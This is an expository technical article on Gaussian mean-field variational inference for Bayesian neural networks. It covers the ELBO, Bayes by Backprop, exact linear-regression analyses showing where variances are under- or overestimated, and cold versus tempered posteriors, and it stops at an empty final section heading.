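# Gaussian variational posteriors over neural-network weights and how closely they approximate the true posterior

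## What a Gaussian posterior over weights is and how it is fitted

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and ordinary training finds one value for each. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over the weights. Settings of the weights that fit the data and were plausible beforehand get more probability, and a prediction is an average over all settings, weighted by their probability. The prediction is uncertain where probable settings give different outputs. This uncertainty is most of the appeal, since a network with one fixed setting doesn't indicate when an input is unlike its training data.

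Nobody can compute the true posterior exactly for a network of useful size. Researchers usually approximate it with a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, and most often one in which all the weights are independent. They have argued since 1992 about how much harm this drastic simplification does.

### A small regression network

In 1998 Barber and Bishop, in *Ensemble Learning for Multi-Layer Networks*, worked with a network small enough to write out in one line:

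$$f(x, w) = \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i\, \sigma(u_i \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $u_i$ holds the weights from the input to hidden unit $i$, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function, $v_i$ is the weight from that unit to the output, and $w$ stands for all the weights. Barber and Bishop used this network with four hidden units to predict Boston house prices from 13 inputs. A constant extra input gives each hidden unit an offset, so the network has 4 × 14 + 4 = 60 weights.

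The prior $p(w)$ is the distribution over the weights before any data arrive, here a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of the observed data $D$ if the weights were $w$. With Gaussian noise of variance $1/\beta$ on the targets $t_n$, it is proportional to $\exp\left(-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\sum_n (f(x_n, w) - t_n)^2\right)$, so a setting with a large squared error has a tiny likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and gives the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

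$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}$$

Predictions for a new input $x$ come from the predictive distribution, $p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$. The predictive variance at $x$ is the variance of $f(x, w)$ when $w$ is drawn from the posterior. Measurement noise adds a further $1/\beta$, which does not shrink with more data.

The hard part is computing the integrals. The denominator $p(D)$, called the evidence, is the integral of likelihood times prior over all 60 weights. A grid with ten points per weight would need $10^{60}$ evaluations of the network, nearly all at points where the posterior is practically zero.

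### The objective, and why its direction matters

Variational inference replaces the integral with a search. It starts from a family of simple distributions $q(w)$ and looks for the member closest to the posterior, where "closest" means the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(w) - \log p(w)]$$

The subscript means that $w$ is drawn from $q$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Putting the posterior in the second slot looks circular, because the posterior is the unknown. Bayes' rule gets around this. Its logarithm is $\log p(w \mid D) = \log p(D \mid w) + \log p(w) - \log p(D)$, and substituting that gives

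$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w)) - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid w)] + \log p(D)$$

The evidence is the one term nobody can compute, and it does not depend on $q$. Rearranged, the equation reads

$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w))}_{\text{ELBO}} + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D))$$

The bracketed part is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). It cannot exceed $\log p(D)$ because the last term cannot be negative. Since the left side is fixed, raising the ELBO lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The first term of the ELBO increases with fit to the data, and the second penalizes moving away from the prior.

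Khan (2025), in *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes*, starts from the fact that the exact posterior maximizes the ELBO when $q$ can be any distribution. All the error in an ideal fit therefore comes from restricting $q$ to a smaller family. The divergence between the best member of that family and the exact posterior is the variational gap, which better optimization cannot reduce.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the order of its arguments strongly affects the result. Here it is the average of $\log q - \log p$ over draws from $q$, where $p$ is the posterior. The divergence is large if $q$ puts probability where the posterior is close to zero, because $\log q - \log p$ is large there. A region where the posterior is high adds nothing if $q$ leaves it out, because no draws come from it. The best $q$ therefore tends to stay where the posterior is high and to be too narrow.

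A one-dimensional posterior made of two equal bumps, at −10 and +10, each with standard deviation 1, shows how strong the effect is. A Gaussian that covers only the right-hand bump has a divergence of log 2, about 0.7 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A wide Gaussian that matches the mean and variance of the whole posterior has a divergence of about 18 nats, because it puts so much probability in the empty stretch between the bumps. If the arguments are reversed, the wide Gaussian has the lower divergence, 1.6 nats against about 99 for the narrow one. The reversed divergence requires an average over draws from the posterior, which are not available, although it might look preferable to anyone who cares about uncertainty.

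### Families of Gaussians and what they cost

A Gaussian over weights has a mean for each weight and a covariance matrix, which gives the variance of each weight and the covariance of each pair. A layer that connects $K$ units to $K$ units has $K^2$ weights. A mean-field Gaussian treats these weights as independent, so it needs only one mean and one variance per weight. A full-covariance Gaussian allows any pair of weights to be correlated, so it needs a full $K^2 \times K^2$ covariance matrix.

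Structured families lie between diagonal and full covariance. The matrix-variate Gaussian, also known as the Kronecker-factored Gaussian, builds the large covariance matrix from two small ones, $V$ for the rows of the weight matrix and $U$ for the columns. The covariance of weights $W_{ij}$ and $W_{kl}$ is $V_{ik} U_{jl}$. Barber and Bishop combined independent variances with a few shared directions along which all the weights vary together.

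| Family | Numbers to store for a $K \times K$ layer | With $K = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | $2K^2$ | 20,000 |
| Matrix-variate | $2K^2 + K$ | 20,100 |
| Independent variances plus one shared direction | $3K^2$ | 30,000 |
| Full covariance | $K^2 + K^2(K^2+1)/2$ | 50,015,000 |

The matrix-variate Gaussian needs almost no extra storage, but it takes more time. *Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) lists order $K^3$ operations for one pass through such a layer with $K$ units, against $K^2$ for mean-field, and cites an efficient structured implementation that still took more than twice as long per pass over the data. For full covariance it lists $K^{12}$. That looks too high, since the standard way to factorize a $K^2 \times K^2$ matrix takes on the order of $K^6$ operations. But even $K^6$ is a trillion for a layer of 100 units, so full covariance is an option only for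 very small networks.

### One training step

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Bayes by Backprop, the most familiar algorithm for fitting a mean-field Gaussian, in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015). It is still standard teaching material. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes for a bachelor's course at Groningen, has a section on it.

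Each weight has a mean $\mu$ and a second parameter $\rho$, which sets the standard deviation through $\sigma = \log(1 + e^{\rho})$ so that $\sigma$ stays positive whatever value $\rho$ takes. The quantity to minimize is the negative ELBO, estimated from a single draw of the weights:

$$F = \log q(w) - \log p(w) - \log p(D \mid w)$$

One step goes as follows.

1. Draw a random number $\varepsilon$ for each weight from a standard Gaussian.
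2. Form the weights, $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$.
3. Run the network with these weights and compute the gradient $g = \partial F / \partial w$. The part of it that depends on the data is the gradient from ordinary backpropagation.
4. Convert $g$ into a gradient for each parameter: $\Delta_\mu = g + \partial F/\partial\mu$ and $\Delta_\rho = g\,\varepsilon/(1+e^{-\rho}) + \partial F/\partial\rho$.
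5. Subtract a small multiple of each from $\mu$ and $\rho$.

The method works because it writes each sampled weight as $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$. A random draw has no derivative with respect to the distribution it came from, but once $\varepsilon$ is fixed, this expression is an ordinary formula in $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so gradients can pass through it.

The fit can be worked through by hand for a model with one weight, $y = wx$, a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, noise of variance 1, and a single observation, $y = 2$ at $x = 1$. The exact posterior is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.71. If the fit starts at $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ and the draw is $\varepsilon = 1$, then $w = 0.5$, the gradient $g$ is −3, and the step-4 formulas give $\Delta_\mu = -1$ and $\Delta_\rho = -1.18$. With a step size of 0.1, the mean moves to 0.1 and the standard deviation to 0.55, both closer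 to their exact values.

A draw of $\varepsilon = -1$ from the same starting point also raises the mean, but it shrinks the standard deviation when it should increase it. The gradient is correct on average over many draws, but any single draw can be badly off. In a network with millions of weights, this noise is a practical problem whether or not an independent Gaussian describes the posterior well.

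With a large dataset, the algorithm trains on small batches and divides the KL term among them. The simplest choice gives each of $M$ batches a fraction $1/M$. Blundell and colleagues preferred halving the fraction from one batch to the next, so that the first of ten batches gets about half of the KL term. To predict, one draws several sets of weights from the fitted $q$, runs the network with each and averages the results. Newer optimizers such as IVON, which has been applied to large language models, fit the same mean-field family with different updates.

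### From MacKay's objection to Bayes by Backprop

Objections to treating the weights as independent predate all of these algorithms. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, used the Laplace approximation, which trains the network to a peak of the posterior and places a Gaussian there whose covariance is set by the curvature at the peak. He called the diagonal version "no good because of the strong posterior correlations in the parameters" (quoted in Farquhar et al.). He also noticed that he needed the full covariance matrix to get predictions that grew less certain away from the data, though he did not explain why in detail.

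A year later Hinton and van Camp proposed the mean-field fit in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They came to it through data compression. A sender can transmit the correct outputs to a receiver who already has the inputs by sending the weights and the network's errors, and noisy weights take fewer bits to send. The expected description length of the weights is the KL divergence from $q$ to the prior, so the total description length is the negative ELBO up to a constant.

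Hinton and van Camp knew of MacKay's finding, but he had measured correlations around a point reached by ordinary training. They argued that a method that adjusts the Gaussian during learning would move toward regions where independent noise does little harm to the fit, because the cost function overstates the information in weights whose noise is correlated. They offered this as a conjecture and said that simulations were under way. It is still the main argument for mean-field approximations. It requires weight settings that fit about equally well but differ in how correlated the weights are around them, and a large network plausibly has far more such settings than a small one.

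In their own small experiment, they predicted the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements, using a network with 521 weights and only 105 training cases. The network's squared error was 0.286 times the error from always guessing the average. The same network scored 0.967 without noise or a penalty and 0.317 with ordinary weight decay (a penalty on large weights), so the gain over a well-tuned conventional method was small.

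When training began with the full weight cost, the optimizer quickly made all the weights equal, and the network output a constant. To avoid this, Hinton and van Camp multiplied the weight cost by 0.05 at first and raised the factor to 1 in stages. They reported that the constant solution still had the lowest total cost of any they had found, and called this "a serious embarrassment" for the minimum description length principle or for their version of it. A better optimizer could not have fixed the problem, which was in the objective.

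Barber and Bishop's 1998 method fitted a full-covariance Gaussian with the same KL objective. For a network with one hidden layer, they reduced the calculation to algebra and one one-dimensional numerical integral. On a toy posterior with two weights, the KL divergence was 41 for the Laplace approximation, 4.6 for the fitted diagonal Gaussian and 3.9 for the fitted full-covariance Gaussian. In that example, nearly all the gain came from fitting the Gaussian globally instead of setting its shape from the curvature at the peak, and correlations added little. The gain was split more evenly in a house-price test, where the mean squared error was 0.33 for Laplace, 0.28 for the diagonal fit and 0.22 with one shared direction of correlation added. That test used one dataset with 128 training examples, and Barber and Bishop called it preliminary.

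Both of these methods depended on a single hidden layer, which kept the integrals manageable. Graves's *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011) replaced the exact integrals with random sampling, which made the method applicable to almost any network. On his slides Graves called it "adaptive weight noise", a fair description of the mean-field fit. Blundell and colleagues removed a bias from his gradients and allowed non-Gaussian priors. On handwritten digits, their networks did about as well as networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

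### What to compare the Gaussian with

Judging an approximation requires some access to the exact posterior, and two substitutes are used in its place. Both go back to Neal's *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* and his reports of 1992 and 1994.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior without assuming any shape for it. It treats the negative log posterior as a landscape and the current weights as a ball resting on it. Each step gives the ball a random push, follows its path using the gradient, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for numerical error. In the limit of a long run, the samples follow the exact posterior, but it is hard to know when a run has been long enough. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) used HMC only for networks with one or two hidden layers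 of 50 units, because they could not be confident that it had converged in deeper ones.

The other reference is the infinite-width Gaussian process. If each layer's prior weight variance is $\sigma_w^2 / N$, where $N$ is the number of inputs to the layer, then as the layers widen the network's outputs at any set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. Such a distribution over functions is called a Gaussian process, and a covariance function $k(x, x')$ describes it completely. With Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$ the posterior has a closed form. The predictive variance at $x$ is

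$$k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K_D + s^2 I)^{-1} k_x$$

where $K_D$ holds the covariances among the training inputs and $k_x$ those between $x$ and the training inputs. This is exact for the infinite network and only approximate for a finite one, though Foong and colleagues found it almost indistinguishable from HMC in a regression test with one layer of 50 hidden units.

The scale of the prior needs care. A common default gives every weight a prior variance of 1 regardless of network size. With ReLU units, which output $\max(0, a)$ for an input $a$, each layer of 50 units then multiplies the variance of the signal by about 25. Foong and colleagues point out that with four such layers the prior standard deviation of the output is around a thousand, for data on a scale of one. A poor approximation to the posterior under such a prior may happen to predict well, but that would not be evidence that it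 resembles the exact posterior.

Practitioners also change the target itself, usually to get better predictions, and there are two ways of doing it. Both use a temperature $T$ below 1:

$$\text{cold posterior: } \; p_T(w) \propto \left[p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\right]^{1/T}$$

$$\text{tempered likelihood: } \; p_T(w) \propto p(D \mid w)^{1/T}\, p(w)$$

In the one-weight example above, the cold posterior at $T = 0.1$ has the same mean of 1, but its standard deviation falls from 0.71 to 0.22. Tempering only the likelihood has the same effect as seeing the observation ten times, so the mean moves to 1.82, close to the observed value of 2, and the standard deviation is 0.30.

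In variational inference, tempering the likelihood means maximizing $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid w)] - T\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w))$, so any recipe that shrinks the KL term by a constant factor tempers the likelihood. Hinton and van Camp's schedule also tempered the likelihood, but it ended at $T = 1$. Many later recipes end with $T$ below 1, and a Gaussian fitted that way approximates a distribution other than the Bayesian posterior.

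### Weights, functions and two tests

The KL divergence in the ELBO compares distributions over weights (weight space), but users of a network mostly care about the distribution over outputs that the weights produce (function space). Passing two weight distributions through the same network never increases the KL divergence between them, so a $q$ that is close to the posterior in weight space is at least as close in function space, though the converse need not hold. This guarantee is of little use for real networks, because the weight-space divergence is rarely small.

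A Gaussian can match the posterior over functions without matching the posterior over weights. In the example with two bumps, suppose that the second bump is the first with two hidden units exchanged, so that both describe the same functions. A Gaussian that matches one bump is then log 2 away from the posterior in weight space but exactly right in function space. A Gaussian can also match the distribution of each weight and still give the wrong distribution over functions. Suppose the output is the sum of 100 weights, each with standard deviation 0.1, and the data have determined the sum almost exactly. An independent Gaussian with the correct distribution for each weight still gives the sum a standard deviation of 1.

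Simple weight distributions can also produce complicated distributions over functions. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar (2022) gives the analogy of transforming uniform random numbers into Gaussian ones. A uniform distribution is a poor approximation to a Gaussian, but a suitable function of uniform random numbers has an exactly Gaussian distribution. A deep network might similarly turn independent Gaussian weights into a complicated distribution over functions. Farquhar exempts uses in which the weights themselves matter, such as continual learning, where the posterior from one task becomes the prior for the next.

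Foong and colleagues therefore judge approximations by their predictions, using two criteria. The family must contain a good approximation to the posterior, and the fitting method must select one. A good approximation keeps the features of the exact predictive distribution that matter for the task.

The two criteria need different experiments. Foong and colleagues tested the first without the ELBO, by adjusting the means and variances of the weights to bring the network's predictive variance as close as possible to a chosen target curve. If this fails, the limitation is in the variational family, and a better optimizer or a different prior will not help. Their theorems prove failures of this kind for networks with one hidden layer, and they apply equally to the diagonal Laplace approximation and every other method that uses independent Gaussian weights.

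For the second criterion, they maximized the ELBO as usual and compared the result with HMC or the Gaussian process. They also ran a stricter version that starts the optimizer at a $q$ already known to predict well. If the predictions get worse while the ELBO goes up, a richer family may be unnecessary, and the objective should change instead.

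## Linear regression, where the approximation can be computed exactly

Linear regression is a neural network with no hidden layer. Its output is $f(x) = \theta \cdot x$, where $\theta$ is a vector of $P$ weights. If the prior and the noise are both Gaussian, the posterior over $\theta$ is exactly Gaussian, so a full-covariance Gaussian has no variational gap. A mean-field Gaussian still has a gap, but only because it leaves out correlations between weights. The posterior has a single mode, and the best fit has a closed-form formula, so sampling noise doesn't affect it.

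Take a prior with mean zero and precision (inverse variance) $\alpha$ for every weight, and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Let $X$ hold one training input per row and $Y$ the targets. The posterior covariance $S$ and mean $\mu$ satisfy

$$S^{-1} = \alpha I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2} X^\top X, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} S X^\top Y$$

The precision matrix $S^{-1}$ does not depend on the targets, so the inputs alone determine the shape of the posterior, and the targets affect only its centre.

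### The best independent Gaussian

Let $q$ have mean $m$ and independent variances $d_1, \dots, d_P$. The KL divergence between two Gaussians has a closed form, which here becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \tfrac12\Big[(m-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(m-\mu) + \sum_p (S^{-1})_{pp}\, d_p - \sum_p \log d_p - \log\det S^{-1} - P\Big]$$

The mean $m$ occurs only in the first term, which is zero at $m = \mu$ and positive everywhere else. The best mean-field Gaussian therefore has exactly the right mean. Each variance occurs only in $(S^{-1})_{pp}\, d_p - \log d_p$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

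$$d_p = \frac{1}{(S^{-1})_{pp}}$$

With these values the first sum equals $P$ and cancels the $-P$ at the end. What remains is the variational gap:

$$\tfrac12\Big[\sum_p \log (S^{-1})_{pp} - \log\det S^{-1}\Big]$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the precision matrix is diagonal. Turner, Berkes and Sahani, in *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*, interpret it as the logarithm of the ratio of the true posterior's volume to the approximation's. Since a KL divergence cannot be negative, the approximation's volume is never larger than the true posterior's.

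The variance $1/(S^{-1})_{pp}$ is the variance that weight $p$ would have if all the other weights were known. The true variance is usually larger because uncertainty about the other weights adds to it, and the mean-field fit leaves that contribution out.

### Nine observations at one input

Suppose there are two weights, $\alpha = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, and nine observations, all at the input $x = (1,1)$. Then

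$$S^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{19}\begin{pmatrix} 10 & -9 \\ -9 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

All nine observations measure the sum $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ and give no information about the difference. If $\theta_1$ is larger than expected, $\theta_2$ is probably smaller, and the two weights have a correlation of −0.9 in the exact posterior. The mean-field fit gives each weight a variance of 1/10 and no correlation, so its variance is 1/10 in every direction. The table compares the predictive variances of the two distributions at inputs of length 1. For the exact posterior, this variance is $x^\top S x$.

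| Input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Mean-field ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the data, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | 1/19 ≈ 0.053 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Across the data, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One weight alone, $(1,0)$ | 10/19 ≈ 0.526 | 0.1 | 0.19 |

On a plot of the two weights, the exact posterior at one standard deviation is an ellipse with half-widths 1 and 0.23, and the mean-field fit is a circle of radius 0.32. The circle is far too short along the ellipse's long axis and too wide along its short axis. The gap is $\tfrac12(2\log 10 - \log 19)$, or 0.83 nats, so the ellipse has 2.3 times the area of the circle.

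The mean-field fit is underconfident at some inputs and overconfident at others. At $(1,1)$, where all the data lie, its predictive variance is 0.2, while the exact posterior gives 0.105. At $(1,-1)$ its predictive variance is again 0.2, while the exact posterior gives 2.

### The older view: too little variance

Most of the literature focuses on the last two rows of that table. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, called such divergences "zero-forcing" and noted that they tend to underestimate the variance. If the posterior is a plateau formed by 100 identical Gaussians side by side, the best single Gaussian is only as wide as one of them.

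*The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) proves that when the true posterior is Gaussian, the best mean-field Gaussian never overestimates the variance of any weight, and underestimates at least one if any weights are correlated. Margossian and Saul credit Turner and Sahani (2011), *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, with an earlier statement of the optimal variances. For two weights with correlation $\rho$, the fitted variance is $1 - \rho^2$ times the true one, which gives the 0.19 in the table. Turner and colleagues found the same factor for neighbouring values in a slowly changing time series. At correlations between 0.9 and 0.999, the fitted variance is roughly 20% to 0.2% of the true variance.

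The size of the variational gap is a poor guide to this error. Margossian and Saul studied a posterior in which every pair of weights has the same positive correlation. Their formulas imply that with 64 weights and a correlation of 0.5, each fitted variance is about half the true one, but the gap is only 1.6 nats, or 0.025 nats per weight. The gap is small because the smaller variances reduce the approximation's volume by nearly as much as the missing correlations increase it. Yet in the direction where all 64 weights rise together, the exact variance is 64 times the mean-field one. As the number of weights grows, the gap per weight goes to zero, but the fitted variances stay about half the true ones.

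Their theorems cover only Gaussian posteriors. To see how far the pattern extends, they fitted mean-field Gaussians to five posteriors from applied statistics and an artificial one with two separate peaks. They calculated the true variances with a formula for the two-peaked posterior and estimated them with long sampling runs for the others. For each of the six posteriors, the fitted variances were too small on average, but a few individual ones were too large.

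One response to overconfidence is to minimize a different divergence. In *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024) proved that if the weights are correlated, a distribution with independent weights can match at most one of three things, whichever divergence is minimized: the variance of each weight, the precision of each weight (the diagonal of $S^{-1}$), or the determinant of the covariance, which determines the entropy of a Gaussian. Minimizing the usual KL divergence matches the precisions, minimizing the reversed one matches the variances, and minimizing a Rényi divergence somewhere between them matches the determinant.

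In the two-weight example, these three choices give each weight a variance of 0.1, 0.526 and 0.229 respectively. All three are larger than the exact variance along the data, 0.053, and the fit with the correct variance for each weight is too large by a factor of ten. Reversing the divergence to remedy overconfidence in the weights would therefore make predictions near the training data worse. Minka had similarly concluded from his own examples that no approximation is best in general, because the best choice depends on which properties of the posterior one wants to keep.

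### Too much variance where the data lie

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) covers the top row of the table. It examines how far the two-weight example generalizes to linear regression with any number of weights and any training inputs. The proofs use the directions $v_1, \dots, v_P$ in which the exact posterior has independent uncertainty (the eigenvectors of $S$), with variances $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_P$. In the example, these directions run along and across the data, with variances 1/19 and 1.

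Each fitted variance $d_p$ is a harmonic mean of the $\delta_q$, with each $\delta_q$ weighted by the squared component of $v_q$ along the axis of weight $p$. The exact variance of weight $p$ is the arithmetic mean with the same weighting. A harmonic mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean, which gives another proof that mean-field underestimates predictive variance on average when test inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. In the example, the exact variance is 0.526, the arithmetic mean of 1/19 and 1, and the fitted variance is 0.1, their harmonic mean.

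But a harmonic mean is also never below its smallest member, so no fitted variance is below the smallest $\delta_q$. In the direction where the exact posterior is most certain, the mean-field variance is therefore at least as large as the exact one. When every weight has the same prior variance, $\delta_q = 1/(\alpha + \gamma_q/\sigma^2)$, where $\gamma_q$ is the sum of squares of the training inputs along $v_q$. The posterior is then most certain in the direction where the inputs vary most, which is the first principal component of the (centred) training inputs.

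The errors in different directions are also related, because the ratio of the mean-field variance to the exact variance along $v_q$, averaged over all $P$ directions, is always exactly 1. In the example the ratios are 1.9 and 0.1. Odgers and colleagues prove this by algebra and write that they have no intuitive explanation for it, but a rescaling argument explains it. The sum of the ratios is $\sum_p (S^{-1})_{pp}\, d_p$. Multiplying every fitted variance by a constant $c$ changes the KL divergence by $\tfrac12\left[(c-1)\sum_p (S^{-1})_{pp}\, d_p - P\log c\right]$. At the best fit, the derivative of this change at $c = 1$ must be zero, so the sum equals $P$. The same argument works for any family of Gaussians that allows this rescaling, including the Kronecker-factored one.

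Their main theorem concerns test inputs distributed like the training inputs. For any weight covariance $A$, the average of $x^\top A x$ over the $N$ training inputs is $\tfrac1N \mathrm{tr}(X^\top X A)$, where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Since $X^\top X = \sigma^2(S^{-1} - \alpha I)$, this average equals

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[\mathrm{tr}(S^{-1}A) - \alpha\, \mathrm{tr}(A)\right]$$

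The first trace is $P$ for the exact covariance, because $S^{-1}S$ is the identity. It is also $P$ for the mean-field covariance $D$, by the rescaling argument. Only the second trace differs:

$$\text{average mean-field variance} - \text{average exact variance} = \frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{N}\left[\mathrm{tr}(S) - \mathrm{tr}(D)\right] \ge 0$$

The bracket is the total amount by which mean-field understates the variances of the weights. The older result therefore implies the newer one, and the more mean-field understates these variances, the more it overstates the variance on inputs like the training data. In the example the bracket is 0.853, and a ninth of that is 0.095, the difference between 0.2 and 0.105.

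The size of the excess depends on how far the prior, rather than the data, determines the weights. The quantity $P - \alpha\,\mathrm{tr}(S)$ is the effective number of weights that the data determine, and the exact average variance is $\sigma^2/N$ times that number. In the example this number is 0.95, close to 1 because all nine measurements are of the same sum. The mean-field fit gives 1.8, as if the data had nearly determined both weights and each contributed its own uncertainty to the prediction. If the data determine every direction in weight space much more tightly than the prior does, the two numbers almost agree and the theorem makes little practical difference. It matters when there are many more weights than informative directions in the data.

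The theorem is about an average, so the approximation can still give too little variance at a single unusual training input. It also requires test inputs to have the same covariance as the training inputs, which is what people usually mean by "in distribution", so it doesn't cover new kinds of input.

### Many weights, few informative directions

The two-weight example extends to any number of weights $P$. If there are still nine observations and each input still has length $\sqrt2$, but with $P$ equal components, each diagonal entry of the precision matrix is $1 + 18/P$.

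| | $P = 2$ | $P = 1024$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact variance along the data | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Exact variance in every direction across the data | 1 | 1 |
| Mean-field variance in every direction | 0.10 | 0.98 |

The prior variance is 1. With 1,024 weights, the exact posterior is as narrow as before along the one direction the data inform, but the mean-field variance is less than 2% below the prior variance. This is because the mean-field variance is the harmonic mean of the exact posterior variances, one small and 1,023 equal to 1. The ratios of mean-field to exact variance still average 1. The mean-field variance is 19 times the exact variance along the data and about 2% too small in each of the other directions.

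Odgers and colleagues ran this experiment with training data confined to one line, at $P = 2$ and $P = 1024$. The mean-field predictions on that line were close to the exact ones with two weights, but almost indistinguishable from the prior with 1,024. They also state a general result, that the mean-field predictive variance returns to its prior value as $P$ grows, but this holds only if the length of the inputs stays fixed, a condition their set-up leaves out. If each component keeps its size instead, the inputs get longer as $P$ grows, but the diagonal entries of the precision matrix stay the same, and so does the mean-field variance of each weight. The mean-field posterior is then no closer to the prior at 1,024 weights than at two. It still gets worse relative to the exact posterior, which becomes more certain along the line as the inputs lengthen.

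Linear regression can also fit curved functions if the inputs first pass through fixed functions. Odgers and colleagues fitted $\mathrm{sinc}(x)$ with 16 and then 1,024 bell-shaped basis functions, each with one weight. The exact posterior gave nearly the same predictions both times. The mean-field predictions were good with 16 basis functions, but their variance was much too large with 1,024.

For real data they used standard UCI regression datasets and 500 bell-shaped basis functions, and fitted the noise, the prior precision and the width of the bells to the training set. They sorted each dataset on one input feature, held out part of it as unfamiliar test data, and split the rest at random into training and familiar test data. For 15 such splits they searched for the factor $T$ by which to multiply the mean-field variances so that the predictions came closest to the exact ones. On the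 training data and the familiar test data the best factor was below 1 under every measure of distance they tried. On the unfamiliar data it was always higher, and often above 1. The two-weight table shows the same pattern. The comparison was with the exact posterior of the same model, so these results measure the quality of the approximation and not how well either posterior predicted the test targets.

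### Repairing the variance with a temperature

Multiplying the fitted variances by $T$ is the same as fitting a cold posterior, whose precision matrix is the exact one divided by $T$. The posterior mean does not change, and the mean-field covariance becomes $TD$. Since $D$ gives too much variance on familiar inputs, some $T$ below 1 corrects it. When all the data lie on one line, a single value of $T$ corrects the variance at every input on that line. In the examples above, that value is 0.53 with two weights and 0.054 with 1,024.

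A tempered likelihood reduces the variance too, but it also pulls the mean closer to the observed targets. Suppose the nine observations at $(1,1)$ average 2 and each temperature is set so that the predictive variance there is correct.

| Fit | Mean at (1,1) | Variance at (1,1) | Variance at (1,−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.895 | 0.105 | 2 |
| Mean-field | 1.895 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean-field, cold posterior, $T = 0.53$ | 1.895 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
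| Mean-field, tempered likelihood, $T = 0.5$ | 1.946 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

The shift in the mean is small here because the data already determine the sum of the weights well. It is larger when the data are weak, as in the earlier example with one weight and one observation. If the prior and likelihood are right, the exact mean is the best prediction and any shift makes the prediction worse, so Odgers and colleagues prefer the cold posterior for prediction. Software for variational inference normally offers only a factor on the KL term, which tempers the likelihood. With a Gaussian prior, however, Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, showed that the tempered and cold posteriors differ only in the variance of the prior, so multiplying both the KL term and the prior variance by $T$ gives the cold posterior.

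The last column shows that the correction worsens the error perpendicular to the data, where the mean-field variance goes from ten times too small to nineteen times too small. Odgers and colleagues tested this on inputs perpendicular to the training line. With two weights, temperatures above 1 gave better predictions on these inputs. With 1,024 weights, a temperature of about 1 was best, because the uncorrected variance was already close to the prior variance, which is correct in those directions. No single temperature therefore works well for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

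As $T$ goes to zero, the fit becomes a single setting of the weights, with no uncertainty. In the larger model, this single setting did much better on familiar inputs than the mean-field fit at $T = 1$, because the exact variance was much closer to zero than to the prior variance.

These results offer a new reason why low temperatures often help Bayesian networks, an effect observed mostly in image classifiers. Earlier explanations attributed it to flaws in the model. Aitchison pointed out that benchmark datasets keep only images on which the labellers agree. If $k$ people gave the same label, the likelihood for that image is one person's likelihood to the power $k$, which is a tempered likelihood with $T = 1/k$. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, argued that the standard likelihood assumes labels are much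 noisier than they are. With 100 classes and a uniform prior over the class probabilities, one labelled image raises the expected probability of its class to only 2%, compared with 50.5% at $T = 0.01$.

If either explanation is right, the data should have more influence than the model gives them, and the shift in the mean helps correct this. Odgers and colleagues agree that a tempered likelihood is the better choice in such cases. Their own mechanism requires only independent weights and concentrated data, so it can operate even when the model is correct. All of these causes could act together, and a low optimal temperature alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

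### From linear models to networks

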